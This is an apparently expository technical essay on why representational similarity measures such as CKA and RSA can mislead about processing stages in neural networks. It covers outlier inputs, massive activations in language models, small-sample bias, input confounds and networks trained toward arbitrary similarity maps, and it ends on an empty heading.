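Suppose a language model reads the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". One neuron in the residual stream records whether the phrase contains a negation, and another records the adjective. The next layer computes the sentiment and writes it to a third neuron, which was previously zero.

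| Phrase | Negation | Adjective | Sentiment added by the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | −10 | −10 | +1 |
| bad | −10 | +10 | −1 |
| not good | +10 | −10 | −1 |
| not bad | +10 | +10 | +1 |

No weighted sum of the first two neurons can separate the positive phrases from the negative ones, so the layer makes this distinction newly available to a linear readout. Yet CKA between the states before and after the layer is √(320,000 / 320,016), or about 0.99998.

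A layer can also change the state greatly without contributing to the output. To show this, we add a copy of each phrase with a full stop at the end, and start again with only the negation and adjective neurons. A layer then writes +100 to a new neuron if there is a full stop and −100 if there is not. No later layer reads that neuron, so deleting the layer would not change the output, but CKA between the states before and after the layer is only 0.014.

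A different measure might handle these two cases better, but no measure of the states can determine whether later layers depend on an earlier one. In the earlier example, where one layer computes sentiment, a later layer might write the sentiment to an output neuron. In network A, this later layer copies it from the sentiment neuron. In network B, it recomputes the sentiment from the negation and the adjective, without using the sentiment neuron.

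The two networks have identical activations at every layer for every phrase, so any similarity measure produces the same map for both. But if we delete the layer that first computed the sentiment, network A fails and network B still gives the right answer. In Kim and Lim's notation, δ is nonzero in A and zero in B. Testing for dependence therefore requires an intervention, or at least some knowledge of the weights, no matter how many ordinary inputs the map includes.

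### What a high score guarantees

A high CKA score gives some information about what later layers could read. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) consider a linear readout that uses a weighted sum of a layer's activations to approximate a target z, which assigns one number to each input. Large weights are penalized. The best readout's output is proportional to XXᵀz for a layer with activations X and to YYᵀz for a layer with activations Y.

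Harvey and colleagues compare the best penalised readouts from two layers by multiplying their values for each input and adding up the products. They average this sum over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated. After normalisation, the average equals linear CKA. A high CKA score therefore means that the two layers' readouts are similar on average over these targets. Penalising the size of the readout's output instead of its weights gives a version of CCA.

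We can also derive a limit for each individual target. Let A and B be XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each divided by its norm. Then ‖A − B‖² = 2(1 − CKA), so for any target z of length 1,

‖Az − Bz‖ ≤ √(2(1 − CKA))

With this scaling, no readout is longer than 1. The readouts can differ by at most 0.11 when CKA is 0.994, and by at most 0.45 when it is 0.90. If one layer has a strong linear signal for some property and CKA is close enough to 1, the other layer must have a similar signal.

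The limit rules out much less when a signal is weak. In the sentiment example, the limit is about 0.007, and the readout has length 0 before the layer acts and about 0.007 afterwards, so an entirely new signal can appear within the limit. A later layer can amplify that signal with large weights. Harvey and colleagues also define a worst-case score over all possible targets, but for centred activations it never exceeds zero, because a target with the same value for every input always gives a readout of zero.

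Procrustes distance gives a stricter guarantee. Harvey and colleagues prove that, with suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between readouts. A small average difference does not imply a small Procrustes distance, because slight differences between the two layers in many dimensions can add up to a large distance.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, extend this kind of guarantee from a single readout to the rest of a network. They consider stitching a first model to a second with a linear map. If R is the second model's own mean squared error, their limit on the error after stitching is equivalent to

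(√R + κ√U)²

Here U is the variance in the second model's representation that a linear map from the first cannot reproduce, and κ is the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify a change in their input. In the earlier example with variances of 90, 5 and 5, U is 10. If R is 1, the limit is 1.7 when κ is 0.1 and 17 when κ is 1. Whether a near-perfect CKA score comes with a useful guarantee therefore depends on the later layers. Insulla and colleagues also note that two representations can work well when stitched together even if they are not closely aligned.

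Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a stronger result for exact matches. If two representations contain the same information about the input, they can equally well support any task determined by that input. But whether they are equally useful in practice depends on what the later layers can compute. In the sentiment example, a readout that can multiply two neurons' activations doesn't need the extra layer, but a linear readout can get the answer only after it. Much of what a network's layers do may be to make information easier to use without adding any.

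Almudévar and Ortega also show that comparing representations by stitching requires a test in both directions. Within one network, a sufficiently flexible map from an earlier layer to a later one will always work, because it can reproduce the layers in between. The reverse map can fail if those layers discarded information that the task needs.

Replacing the random targets with the property that a proposed stage supposedly computes would be more informative. Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparisons with a fixed target could help test specific hypotheses. With sentiment as the target, the similarity between the readouts before and after the layer is exactly zero, while the CKA is 0.99998.

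## Blocks produced by outliers, input choice and small samples

The large components that dominate a CKA score can come from a handful of inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found this in their ResNets by measuring how far each test image lay along the first principal component of layers inside a block. A few images had values orders of magnitude above the median. The same images stood out in different layers of a block, which explains why those layers had similar first components. In networks without blocks, no separate group of images stood out, and the images with the largest values differed between layers.

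The dominant images in each network shared a background colour. It was blue in one ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, and white in a second network with the same design but a different random start. To test whether the colour itself mattered, the researchers copied the top-left pixel of a dominant image across the whole frame and fed these plain images to both networks. In the first network, plain blue produced larger activations than the original photographs did, while plain white produced much smaller ones. The second network showed the opposite pattern. This difference explains why layers inside a block had not resembled their counterparts in separately trained copies.

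The researchers then recomputed the similarity maps without the dominant images. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three training runs they examined, and removing the top 1% was enough in one run.

A small calculation shows how so few images can have this effect. Suppose the typical squared norm of an activation is 1, and 1% of the images lie 30 units from the rest, in a direction that two layers share. The remaining variation in one layer is unrelated to that in the other, and in each layer it is spread evenly over 25 components. The shared component has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 30² = 8.91, so CKA is 8.91² / (8.91² + 25 × 0.04²), or 0.9995. Without those images, CKA is close to 0, provided that many other images remain.

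Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component carried more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the blocks without reducing accuracy. A 110-layer network scored 94.4% on CIFAR-10 with the penalty and 94.3% without it, and a 218-layer network scored 75.1% with it and 74.1% without it on a hundred-class version of the task. The researchers caution that the penalty may have helped for reasons unrelated to the blocks, but networks of this kind can evidently classify images well without a block.

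A stable block can also hide changes in what the layers represent. In a 110-layer network, the map changed little after the first 20 of 300 passes through the training data, but the set of dominant images kept changing long afterwards.

Using a different version of CKA may not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tried one version that compares only the directions of activations and another based on the distances between them, and both were still sensitive to the dominant images. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, used measures that compare each input only with its nearest neighbours, and the blocks in a ResNet-50 weakened or disappeared. However, such measures also discard real large-scale differences between groups of inputs, so a block's disappearance doesn't prove that an outlier caused it.

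To detect dominant inputs, researchers can plot every input's position along the first component and redraw the map without any small group that stands apart. As a control, they can remove the same number of random inputs instead. If the block disappears only when the outliers are removed, the map is no evidence that the layers represent the other inputs similarly. The layers might still do something important for the outliers. Earlier experiments found that deleting layers from a block barely changed overall accuracy, but an average over all the test images could hide a drop in accuracy on the few with blue backgrounds.

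### The first token in language models

In many language models, the first token of a text has an effect similar to that of the blue photographs. A token is a word or part of a word. Each transformer layer uses attention to move information between tokens, then processes each token separately with a feed-forward network. Attention uses several "heads", each of which assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token even when it carries no useful information, a pattern known as an attention sink.

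In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) connected these sinks to the geometry of the residual stream. They ran about 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models. Within the first few layers, the norm of the first token's activations rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, an example of a massive activation. At about the same depth, many heads shifted their attention to the first token and the entropy of the activations fell sharply.

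Let X be the matrix of activations for one text, with one row per token, and let pⱼ be the share of the total squared activation that lies along the j-th strongest direction of X. The entropy is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is zero when all of the squared activation lies along one direction. The researchers use "compression" to mean low entropy, and they prove that a massive activation necessarily causes it.

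Let M be the squared norm of the first token's activations and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The theorem is

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where σ₁² is the squared activation along the strongest direction. The proof is short. The first token's own direction carries M from that token and αR from the others, and the strongest direction must carry at least as much. Dividing by the total, M + R, gives a lower limit on the strongest direction's share:

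p = (c + α) / (c + 1), with c = M/R

Entropy is highest when the remaining share, 1 − p, is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions. This gives an upper limit:

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

The entropy of a 200-token text can be at most 7.6 bits. If the first token has a norm of 100 and the others have a norm of 1 and are perpendicular to it, the strongest direction carries at least 98% of the total squared norm and the entropy cannot exceed 0.29 bits. If the first token's norm is 1,000, the limit is 0.004 bits.

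These limits hold whatever information the other 199 tokens carry. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, a small language model, the measured entropy almost equalled the theoretical limit, so the first token accounted for nearly all the compression. Low entropy in those layers is therefore not evidence that the model has compressed the meaning of the text. Testing for that would require measuring the entropy again without the first token.

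An ablation confirmed that the massive activation was the cause. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed the first layer's feed-forward update for the first token only. That token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink at the first token dropped from 0.85 or more to zero. In some other models, the massive activation builds up over several layers, and removing one of the updates only partly reduced the compression.

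From these results Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues infer three phases, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine:

| Phase | Approximate depth | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | Heads spread their attention widely and gather context |
| Compress | 20–85% | Heads attend to the first token, which adds almost nothing, so little information moves between tokens |
| Refine | 85–100% | The tokens' norms become more equal, and heads attend to particular positions, such as the previous token |

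Separate tests of what the layers contain partly support the scheme. Simple classifiers trained on the activations did best at 25% to 75% of the depth, whereas next-token predictions decoded from each layer kept improving until the end. But the boundaries vary, and in some models the mixing phase lasts only one layer. The other tokens' norms also start to rise at 40% to 60% of the depth, long before the refining phase begins.

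The scheme may also miss changes that occur without massive activations appearing or disappearing. In sufficiently large models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed nearly flat until 40% to 60% of the way through the network, then rose sharply. The researchers considered a separate phase there but rejected it because massive activations neither appeared nor disappeared. That is a weak reason to exclude a stage if a stage means a distinct step in the computation.

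The study measured entropy within each text, but a massive activation affects a CKA map only if it is among the activations being compared. When each token is a separate row, the first tokens are a small group of extreme outliers, and the middle layers can look almost identical because they share these outliers. The outliers are absent when researchers record only the last token of each longer text. When researchers average over tokens, the first token contributes its activation divided by the length of the text, so texts of different lengths can differ along one large component that reflects little except length.

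### When an outlier marks a change in function

Massive activations can produce clean boundaries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early updates create these activations and a few late ones cancel them. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward network in layer 2 adds the extreme values and the one in layer 31 adds their opposites. In the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, layer 7 adds them and layers 35 and 36 cancel them. In the affected channels (individual numbers in the residual stream), the updates in between are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. A map dominated by those channels would show a long block between these points even if every intermediate layer did something different.

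However, the start of such a block can coincide with a real change in how the model works. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attention sinks emerge in the layer after the one that creates the massive activation. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. The start of a block can thus be a good clue to where attention changes, but it may be a layer or two early.

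The geometry can also change while the attention pattern stays the same. Sun and colleagues changed how a model rescales its activations between layers, which suppressed the massive activations but preserved the attention sinks. This is compatible with the Llama 3 ablation. A model that has learned to use a massive activation to form its sinks may fail to form them when that activation is removed, but a model trained with another design can form them in a different way. The same change in function may therefore be clearly visible in one model's similarity map and barely visible in another's.

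Researchers disagree about whether transformers need massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that they could suppress either the activations or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, and concluded that the two occur together mainly because of the architecture. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that massive activations serve a function. Vemula split the residual stream into one part for intermediate work and a protected part from which the model produced its output. If massive activations arise only because one stream has to do both jobs, the protected part should not need them.

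The outlier reappeared in the protected part of models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, the most prominent channel was 3.4 times as strong at the first token as on average, compared with 1.0 times in a standard model. It was also smaller, at 7 times the median channel instead of 28 times.

This suggests that training readily produces such outliers, but a comparison model in Vemula's study casts doubt on whether they are necessary. In that model, normalising the vectors from which heads compute their attention weights reduced the outlier to 6.8 times the median and removed its concentration on the first token. All the 290-million-parameter models still predicted text about equally well.

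Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, tested how much a few channels affect a CKA map. They were training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the larger Qwen3-4B, and compared every layer of one with every layer of the other. Before this training, CKA averaged 0.98 across the middle layers, even though the small model scored 24.5% on a set of mathematics problems and the large one scored 82.9%. The researchers then removed the largest 1% of channels (20 of 2,048 in the small model and 25 of 2,560 in the large one). The best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth, which showed that the original map had hidden some of the correspondence between the models.

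The models also differed in the depth at which their answers became readable. Yang and colleagues decoded each layer's activations into a predicted next token and compared it with the token the model produced. In the large model, agreement stayed near zero until 63% of the way through the layers and then jumped. In the small model, it rose gradually from layer 12 of 28. High CKA in the middle layers did not mean that the two models had reached the same point in producing an answer.

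The largest channels can distort a similarity score, but they were still useful for training. The small model did worse when the researchers excluded these channels from the part of the training objective that aligned the two models' activations and kept that part active throughout. In one such setup, its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 42.0%.

Researchers can check for this confound by redrawing the map without the first token of each text, and separately without the largest channels. If a block disappears, they can look at whether attention changes at its edges and whether removing the massive activation changes later computation. The ablation in Llama 3 is good evidence that later attention depends on one early update, but it doesn't show that the whole middle of the network carries out a single step.

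### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two layers can also look alike because both preserve similarities already present in the inputs. If two photographs have nearly the same pixels, the early layers of almost any network will place them close together. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this by adding large amounts of random noise to the weights of two ResNets. At the first layer, CKA between these networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10, although the second pair should have had much more in common.

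Their correction starts with the table of similarities between inputs, K, that CKA compares. They compute the same kind of table from the raw inputs, K₀, and subtract as much of it as possible:

K′ = K − aK₀

The number a minimizes the sum of the squared remaining entries. CKA then compares what is left of the two layers' tables, after a small adjustment that keeps them valid for the formula. This correction lowered the score to 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which restored the expected order.

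Suppose each layer's centred table is the input table plus a remainder, and the remainders are unrelated to each other and to the inputs. If the input table has a squared norm of 9 and each remainder has a squared norm of 1, the CKA between two layers is 9/10. Subtracting the input table leaves only the remainders, so CKA drops to about zero.

The comparison of scrambled networks used only 20 images, so the small sample may have contributed to the high scores. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They tested whether each pair was more alike than pairs of randomised networks at eight successive points in the architecture. At the fourth point, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the pairs as more alike, depending on the randomisation method, while the corrected version identified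 all of them. From the fifth point on, neither version identified more than 4%. The correction thus mattered most in the earlier layers, where the input's own structure is strongest.

The simplest way to check a proposed early stage is to include the raw inputs in the similarity map as if they were another layer. If the block extends to the inputs, the first layers may only be preserving what they receive. Redrawing the map with Cui and colleagues' correction, or for a network with random weights, gives further evidence. But the correction can remove too much. A network may preserve some similarities between inputs because later layers depend on them.

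Categories in the data create a related problem. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries in a 2026 challenge on representational alignment, argues that CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual inputs. Agreement about categories dominates the score when the images span many categories. The vision models that aligned most closely under CKA had the lowest capacity. The paper attributes this to their having little capacity to represent anything except the distinctions that any competent classifier makes. When the comparison used only images of dog breeds, differences between architectures became visible.

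Suppose half of a layer's variance separates ten categories and is spread evenly over nine components, while the other half separates images within the categories and is spread evenly over 100. If two such layers separate the categories in the same way but the images within them in unrelated ways, their CKA is 0.92 across all the images and about zero across images from a single category.

A late block could arise in this way in a similarity map once a classifier has separated its categories. The separation would be real, but the layers in the block might still process the details of each image differently. Researchers can check this by redrawing the map with inputs from one category, or by first subtracting each category's average activation. They should also keep the original map, because a step that distinguishes dogs from cars may not show up in a comparison that contains only dogs.

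### Too few inputs

With too few inputs, even unrelated representations get a high CKA score. This happens because of the diagonal of the table K = XXᵀ, where each input is compared with itself. Suppose there are n inputs and a layer has p neurons with independent random activations of variance 1. Each diagonal entry is a sum of p squares, so it is about p. Each entry off the diagonal is a sum of p random products that largely cancel, so its typical size is only √p.

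For two unrelated layers of this kind, multiplying the tables entry by entry gives about np² from the diagonals and roughly zero from everything else. The squared norm of each table is about np² + n²p. Therefore

CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n)

With 4,096 neurons and 100 inputs, the score is about 0.98, although the layers have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a slightly more exact formula. For layers of equal width, it is p / (p + n + 1), where p is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs.

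Real layers do not vary equally in every direction. Repeating the calculation with unequal variances replaces p with the effective dimension D. The table gives the expected score for two unrelated layers with the same effective dimension:

| Number of inputs | D = 4,096 | D = 400 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

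This bias alone can create a block. Suppose the effective dimension is 400 in a network's middle layers and 20 in its outer layers, and no two layers are related. With 100 inputs, any two middle layers score about 0.80, any two outer layers about 0.17, and a middle and an outer layer about 0.36. The heat map would show a bright square in the middle with clear edges. Layers of a real network are related, so the scores would also reflect genuine similarity, but the bias would still inflate them more for layers with a higher effective dimension.

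Murphy and colleagues found the same bias in comparisons between image classifiers and brain scans. They shuffled the brain responses so they no longer matched the images shown to the classifier. Ordinary CKA scores barely fell, and they did not fall at all for recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased CKA scores were about zero for both shuffled and random data.

The debiased estimator leaves out the comparison of each input with itself. It sets the diagonal of each table to zero and centres the remaining entries as follows:

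ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − (row sum + column sum)/(n − 2) + (total sum)/((n − 1)(n − 2))

Here aᵢⱼ is the original entry, and the sums are over its row, its column and the whole table. The diagonal remains zero. The debiased score is the cosine similarity between the two adjusted tables. It averages about zero for unrelated layers and can be negative. In the toy example with black and white cats and dogs, it is 0.69, the same as the earlier RSA score.

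Nguyen and colleagues already used an unbiased estimator of this kind, so small samples do not explain the blocks in their ResNets. The correction assumes that researchers have recorded all the neurons of interest. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, 2025) shows that recording only some of them introduces another bias, and offers an estimator that corrects for both. This second bias matters most for brain recordings, but it can also affect a study that samples a few channels from a large model.

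A permutation baseline works for any similarity measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one representation many times, so that its inputs no longer match those of the other, and compute the score after each shuffle. They take a high value from the resulting distribution, usually the 95th percentile, as the threshold τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

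(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and any negative result becomes zero. If s is 0.98 and τ is 0.976, the calibrated score is only 0.17. In simulations, this removed the inflation and closely matched the analytical correction for CKA.

The correction changed the conclusion of a well-known comparison between vision and language models. Under uncorrected CKA, their representations had appeared to become more alike as the models improved. After correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation was still about 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours.

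Part of the original trend came from choosing the best match among many pairs of layers. Deeper models offer more pairs, so their highest score tends to be larger even when the layers are unrelated. To correct for this, the researchers apply each shuffle to all layers of one model, find the highest score again, and use these maximums as the baseline. Anyone who searches a map for its sharpest boundary faces the same problem and should repeat the entire search on the reference data.

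For stages within one network, however, shuffled inputs are a weak baseline. Almost any two layers of the same network will be more alike than chance, because the later layer's activations are computed from the earlier layer's. A score above the shuffled baseline is therefore not purely a small-sample effect, but the network of random updates would score above it too. Tokens from one text are also related, so researchers need to shuffle in a way that preserves those relationships, for example by exchanging whole texts of equal length. They can also check the sample size by doubling the number of inputs. If the debiased scores or the edges of a block change substantially, the original sample was too small to locate a boundary.

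## Changing the similarity map without changing the output

Even without outliers or small-sample bias, a similarity map can be a poor guide to function, because networks with nearly the same outputs can have very different maps. Davari and colleagues showed this by choosing a map in advance and training a network to produce it.

### Training a network towards a chosen map

They started with a small convolutional network that classified 85.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They then trained altered versions of it to minimise a loss with two parts:

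L = L_output + λ L_map

The output loss penalises differences between the altered network's outputs and the original's for the same images. The map loss penalises differences between the altered network's CKA map, M, and the target map, T:

L_map = Σᵢⱼ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)

For small differences, each term is about half the squared difference. The weight λ started at 500. Whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far below the original's, the program multiplied λ by 0.8 to protect the outputs. Otherwise it divided λ by 0.8 to push the map closer to its target.

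| Network | Target map | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | First and last layers similar | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Small convolutional network | All layers similar | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Small convolutional network | All layers dissimilar | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Vision transformer | All blocks similar | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Vision transformer | All blocks dissimilar | 88.7% | 85.2% |
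| ResNet-34, twice the normal width | Map of the normal-width network | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-34, four times the normal width | Map of the normal-width network | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-34, five times the normal width | Map of the normal-width network | 93.7% | 93.2% |

In the small network, Davari and colleagues could make all the layers look alike or all look different while losing about half a percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images also barely changed, averaging 66.0% for the original network and 65.5% to 66.0% for the altered versions. In the vision transformer, making the blocks dissimilar was harder and reduced accuracy by 3.5 points. Residual connections may explain this, because each block has to change the running sum a lot before it stops resembling its earlier state.

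The researchers also produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a sword, and a bow and arrow, using networks with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. The pictures were recognisable but imperfect, partly because the researchers prioritised accuracy. The formula for CKA also rules out some pictures. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two layers' centred similarity tables, so if layer 1 scores 0.9 with both layer 2 and layer 3, layers 2 and 3 must score at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62 with each other.

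The experiment with wide ResNets is the most relevant to processing stages. Their maps had distinctive structures that the thin network's map lacked, and the training removed these structures almost completely. The new maps still resembled the thin network's when the researchers replaced the CIFAR-10 photographs with microscope images of lymph node tissue. A map can therefore persist across very different inputs even though the network could have performed equally well with a different map.

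Davari and colleagues did not specify how the optimiser should change the maps. To see what it had done, they plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar. Some images from a single class had moved far away from all the other images, which is the kind of shift their theorem describes. This shift lowers CKA when only one of the two layers has it, but it can raise CKA when both layers separate the same images from the rest, as happened with the dominant images in Nguyen and colleagues' ResNets.

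Davari and colleagues also found misleading similarity in networks whose maps they had not manipulated. They compared three versions of a nine-layer network: one trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, one trained to memorise random labels, and one left untrained with random weights. Across five random starts, the early layers of the network trained on correct labels had fairly high CKA scores with those of the other two. Yet the filters in the first two layers (the small patterns of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image) looked completely different.

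Layers with different filters could still do the same thing, because many sets of filters can preserve the same distances between images. The researchers found stronger evidence that the layers do different things by training simple classifiers on each layer's activations. The results indicated that some layers' features were more useful than others for recognising the images. Similarity inherited from the inputs probably explains much of the high CKA.

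### Matching distance tables from different features

RSA scores can mislead in a similar way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built pairs of systems that responded to different features of their inputs but produced closely matching distance tables. The first pair were simple mathematical systems whose inputs were points on a plane. The similarity between two points depended on the straight-line distance between them in one system and on the angle between them, as seen from the origin, in the other.

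The researchers gave both systems 100 points in two clusters, centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres were 9.9 units apart and the cosine of the angle between them was 0.25, so both systems separated the clusters and their tables were highly correlated. The researchers then moved the clusters to (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres were also 9.9 units apart but lay in the same direction from the origin, so the cosine was 1. The distance-based system still separated the clusters, the angle-based system mostly did not, and the correlation between their tables was low. Neither system had changed, so the earlier match came from the choice of inputs.

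To test this in real networks, Dujmović and colleagues trained one image classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on copies with a single added pixel, whose location indicated the photograph's class. They arranged the ten locations so that the distances between them matched the distances between the classes in the first classifier, with a rank correlation above 0.90.

The networks trained with the pixel classified almost perfectly when it was present and at about chance when it was absent, so they had learned to use little besides the pixel. The ordinary network ignored it. Yet on images containing the pixel, RSA scores between the two kinds of network were about as high as those between two ordinary networks. The scores fell sharply when the researchers trained networks with pixel locations that did not match the ordinary network's distances. They were also low for every arrangement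 of pixel locations when the test images had no pixel.

The same method worked with brain recordings. The researchers used 3,200 images in eight categories and recordings from the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of macaques, a visual area associated with recognising objects. This time they added a patch of 5 by 5 pixels to the images, and placed it so that the distances between its locations matched the distances between categories in the recordings. Networks that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' distance table about as well as networks trained on natural images. The supplement to an earlier version of the study, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between the two kinds of network (p = 0.38).

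Such a precise arrangement may be unlikely to occur by accident, so in their last simulation the researchers placed the pixels without using any brain data. They put the locations for animals and people close together and those for objects further away, and they put the locations for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained on these pixels matched the distance table from human IT about as well as ordinary networks did (p = 0.65 for the difference), while networks trained with random locations scored significantly lower. A crude hierarchy of categories was evidently enough to produce a competitive match, although the p-value does not prove that the scores were equal.

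Many features of real photographs could follow such a hierarchy. Cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other more than either resembles a ship in shape, colour and texture. Within one network, an early layer that responds to background colour and a later layer that responds to object type can have similar distance tables if the photographs show ships on blue water and animals on green grass. Changing the backgrounds would show which of the two features each layer responds to.

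Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not show whether such confounds caused the matches in published research. But a 2024 workshop version, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that these confounds "likely exist" in the datasets researchers use. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, extend the criticism from RSA to scores that measure how well a network predicts IT activity.

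### Turning noise into a high score

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, used tables of random numbers instead of a network. They created a table the same size as each recording from five experiments on monkeys, then adjusted the numbers step by step to increase the table's similarity score with the recording. During this process, they trained simple classifiers on the numbers to decode what the monkey was seeing or doing, and compared the results with decoding from the real recordings.

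In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. The recordings came from the frontal eye field, a region in the front of the brain. The optimised numbers reached a CKA score near 1, but the feature the monkey had to attend to was still decoded less accurately from them than from the recordings. A nearly perfect score therefore did not guarantee that the numbers contained the task-relevant information.

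The researchers also looked for the score at which decoding had risen 90% of the way from chance to its level in the real recording. For one set of recordings from the prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity measure. A score based on Procrustes distance had to exceed about 0.5 for the prefrontal data but about 0.8 for the frontal eye field, even though the monkeys' tasks were similar. A fixed cutoff for "similar" layers is hard to justify if the meaning of a score varies this much.

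Cloos and colleagues traced these differences to how strongly each measure weights large components. Suppose we replace one principal component of a representation, component k, with random noise of the same variance. The CKA between the original and the altered version is then approximately

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of component i. For a related measure, normalised Bures similarity (NBS), the variances are not squared:

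NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ

The Procrustes score is 1 − (2/π) arccos(NBS), so it falls steeply when NBS drops slightly below 1. If the variances are 90, 5 and 5, replacing one of the small components gives a CKA of 0.997, an NBS of 0.95 and a Procrustes score of 0.80.

When Cloos and colleagues optimised pairs of scores together on the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Procrustes distance is therefore a useful second check on a block in a CKA map. However, no network layer computed the optimised tables from an input, so the results show which combinations of scores are possible but not which ones training produces.

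### What the manipulations prove

The many altered networks that Davari and colleagues produced prove that a network's input-output behaviour does not determine its similarity map, since one clear counterexample would be enough.

Being able to change a similarity map deliberately without changing the output doesn't show that maps from ordinary networks are misleading. Davari and colleagues say that they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. They recommend particular caution when researchers do not know how a model was trained, as with many downloadable models, and suggest using several similarity measures. Dujmović and colleagues similarly say that they are criticizing certain inferences from RSA, not RSA itself.

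A more basic objection is that equal accuracy does not imply equal outputs, let alone equal computation. Two networks with accuracies of 85.9% and 85.5% could disagree on as many as 28.6% of the images if they never made a mistake on the same one. The output loss penalizes such disagreement, so the true figure is probably much lower, but accuracy alone cannot rule out a disagreement that large.

Even if the outputs were identical, the altered network might reach them differently. The optimiser could change weights throughout the network, and it may have moved computations from one layer to another. If so, the new map could correctly reflect a new mechanism. To find out, researchers could delete or swap the same layers in both networks and compare the effects. If the effects matched while the maps differed, the maps would be misleading about function. If the effects changed along with the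 maps, that would support using maps to study mechanisms. Davari and colleagues do not report such a test.

Exact constructions, such as adding a neuron that no later layer uses, therefore provide most of the evidence that a similarity map can change while the useful computation stays fixed. The optimised networks show instead that ordinary training methods can find very different maps, with little reduction in accuracy, when the loss function favours them.

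A processing stage depends on what the layers do with their inputs, and systems with the same distances between their states can do different things. Holism about representation is therefore little help in identifying stages. On this view, a state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states, so two systems with the same distances represent the world in the same way. Some philosophers would therefore question whether a match between distance tables can be misleading. The supplement to Dujmović and colleagues' study describes an objection to holism from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog would occupy the same position in both systems, but the two people would represent it differently.

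### Misleading scores after ordinary training

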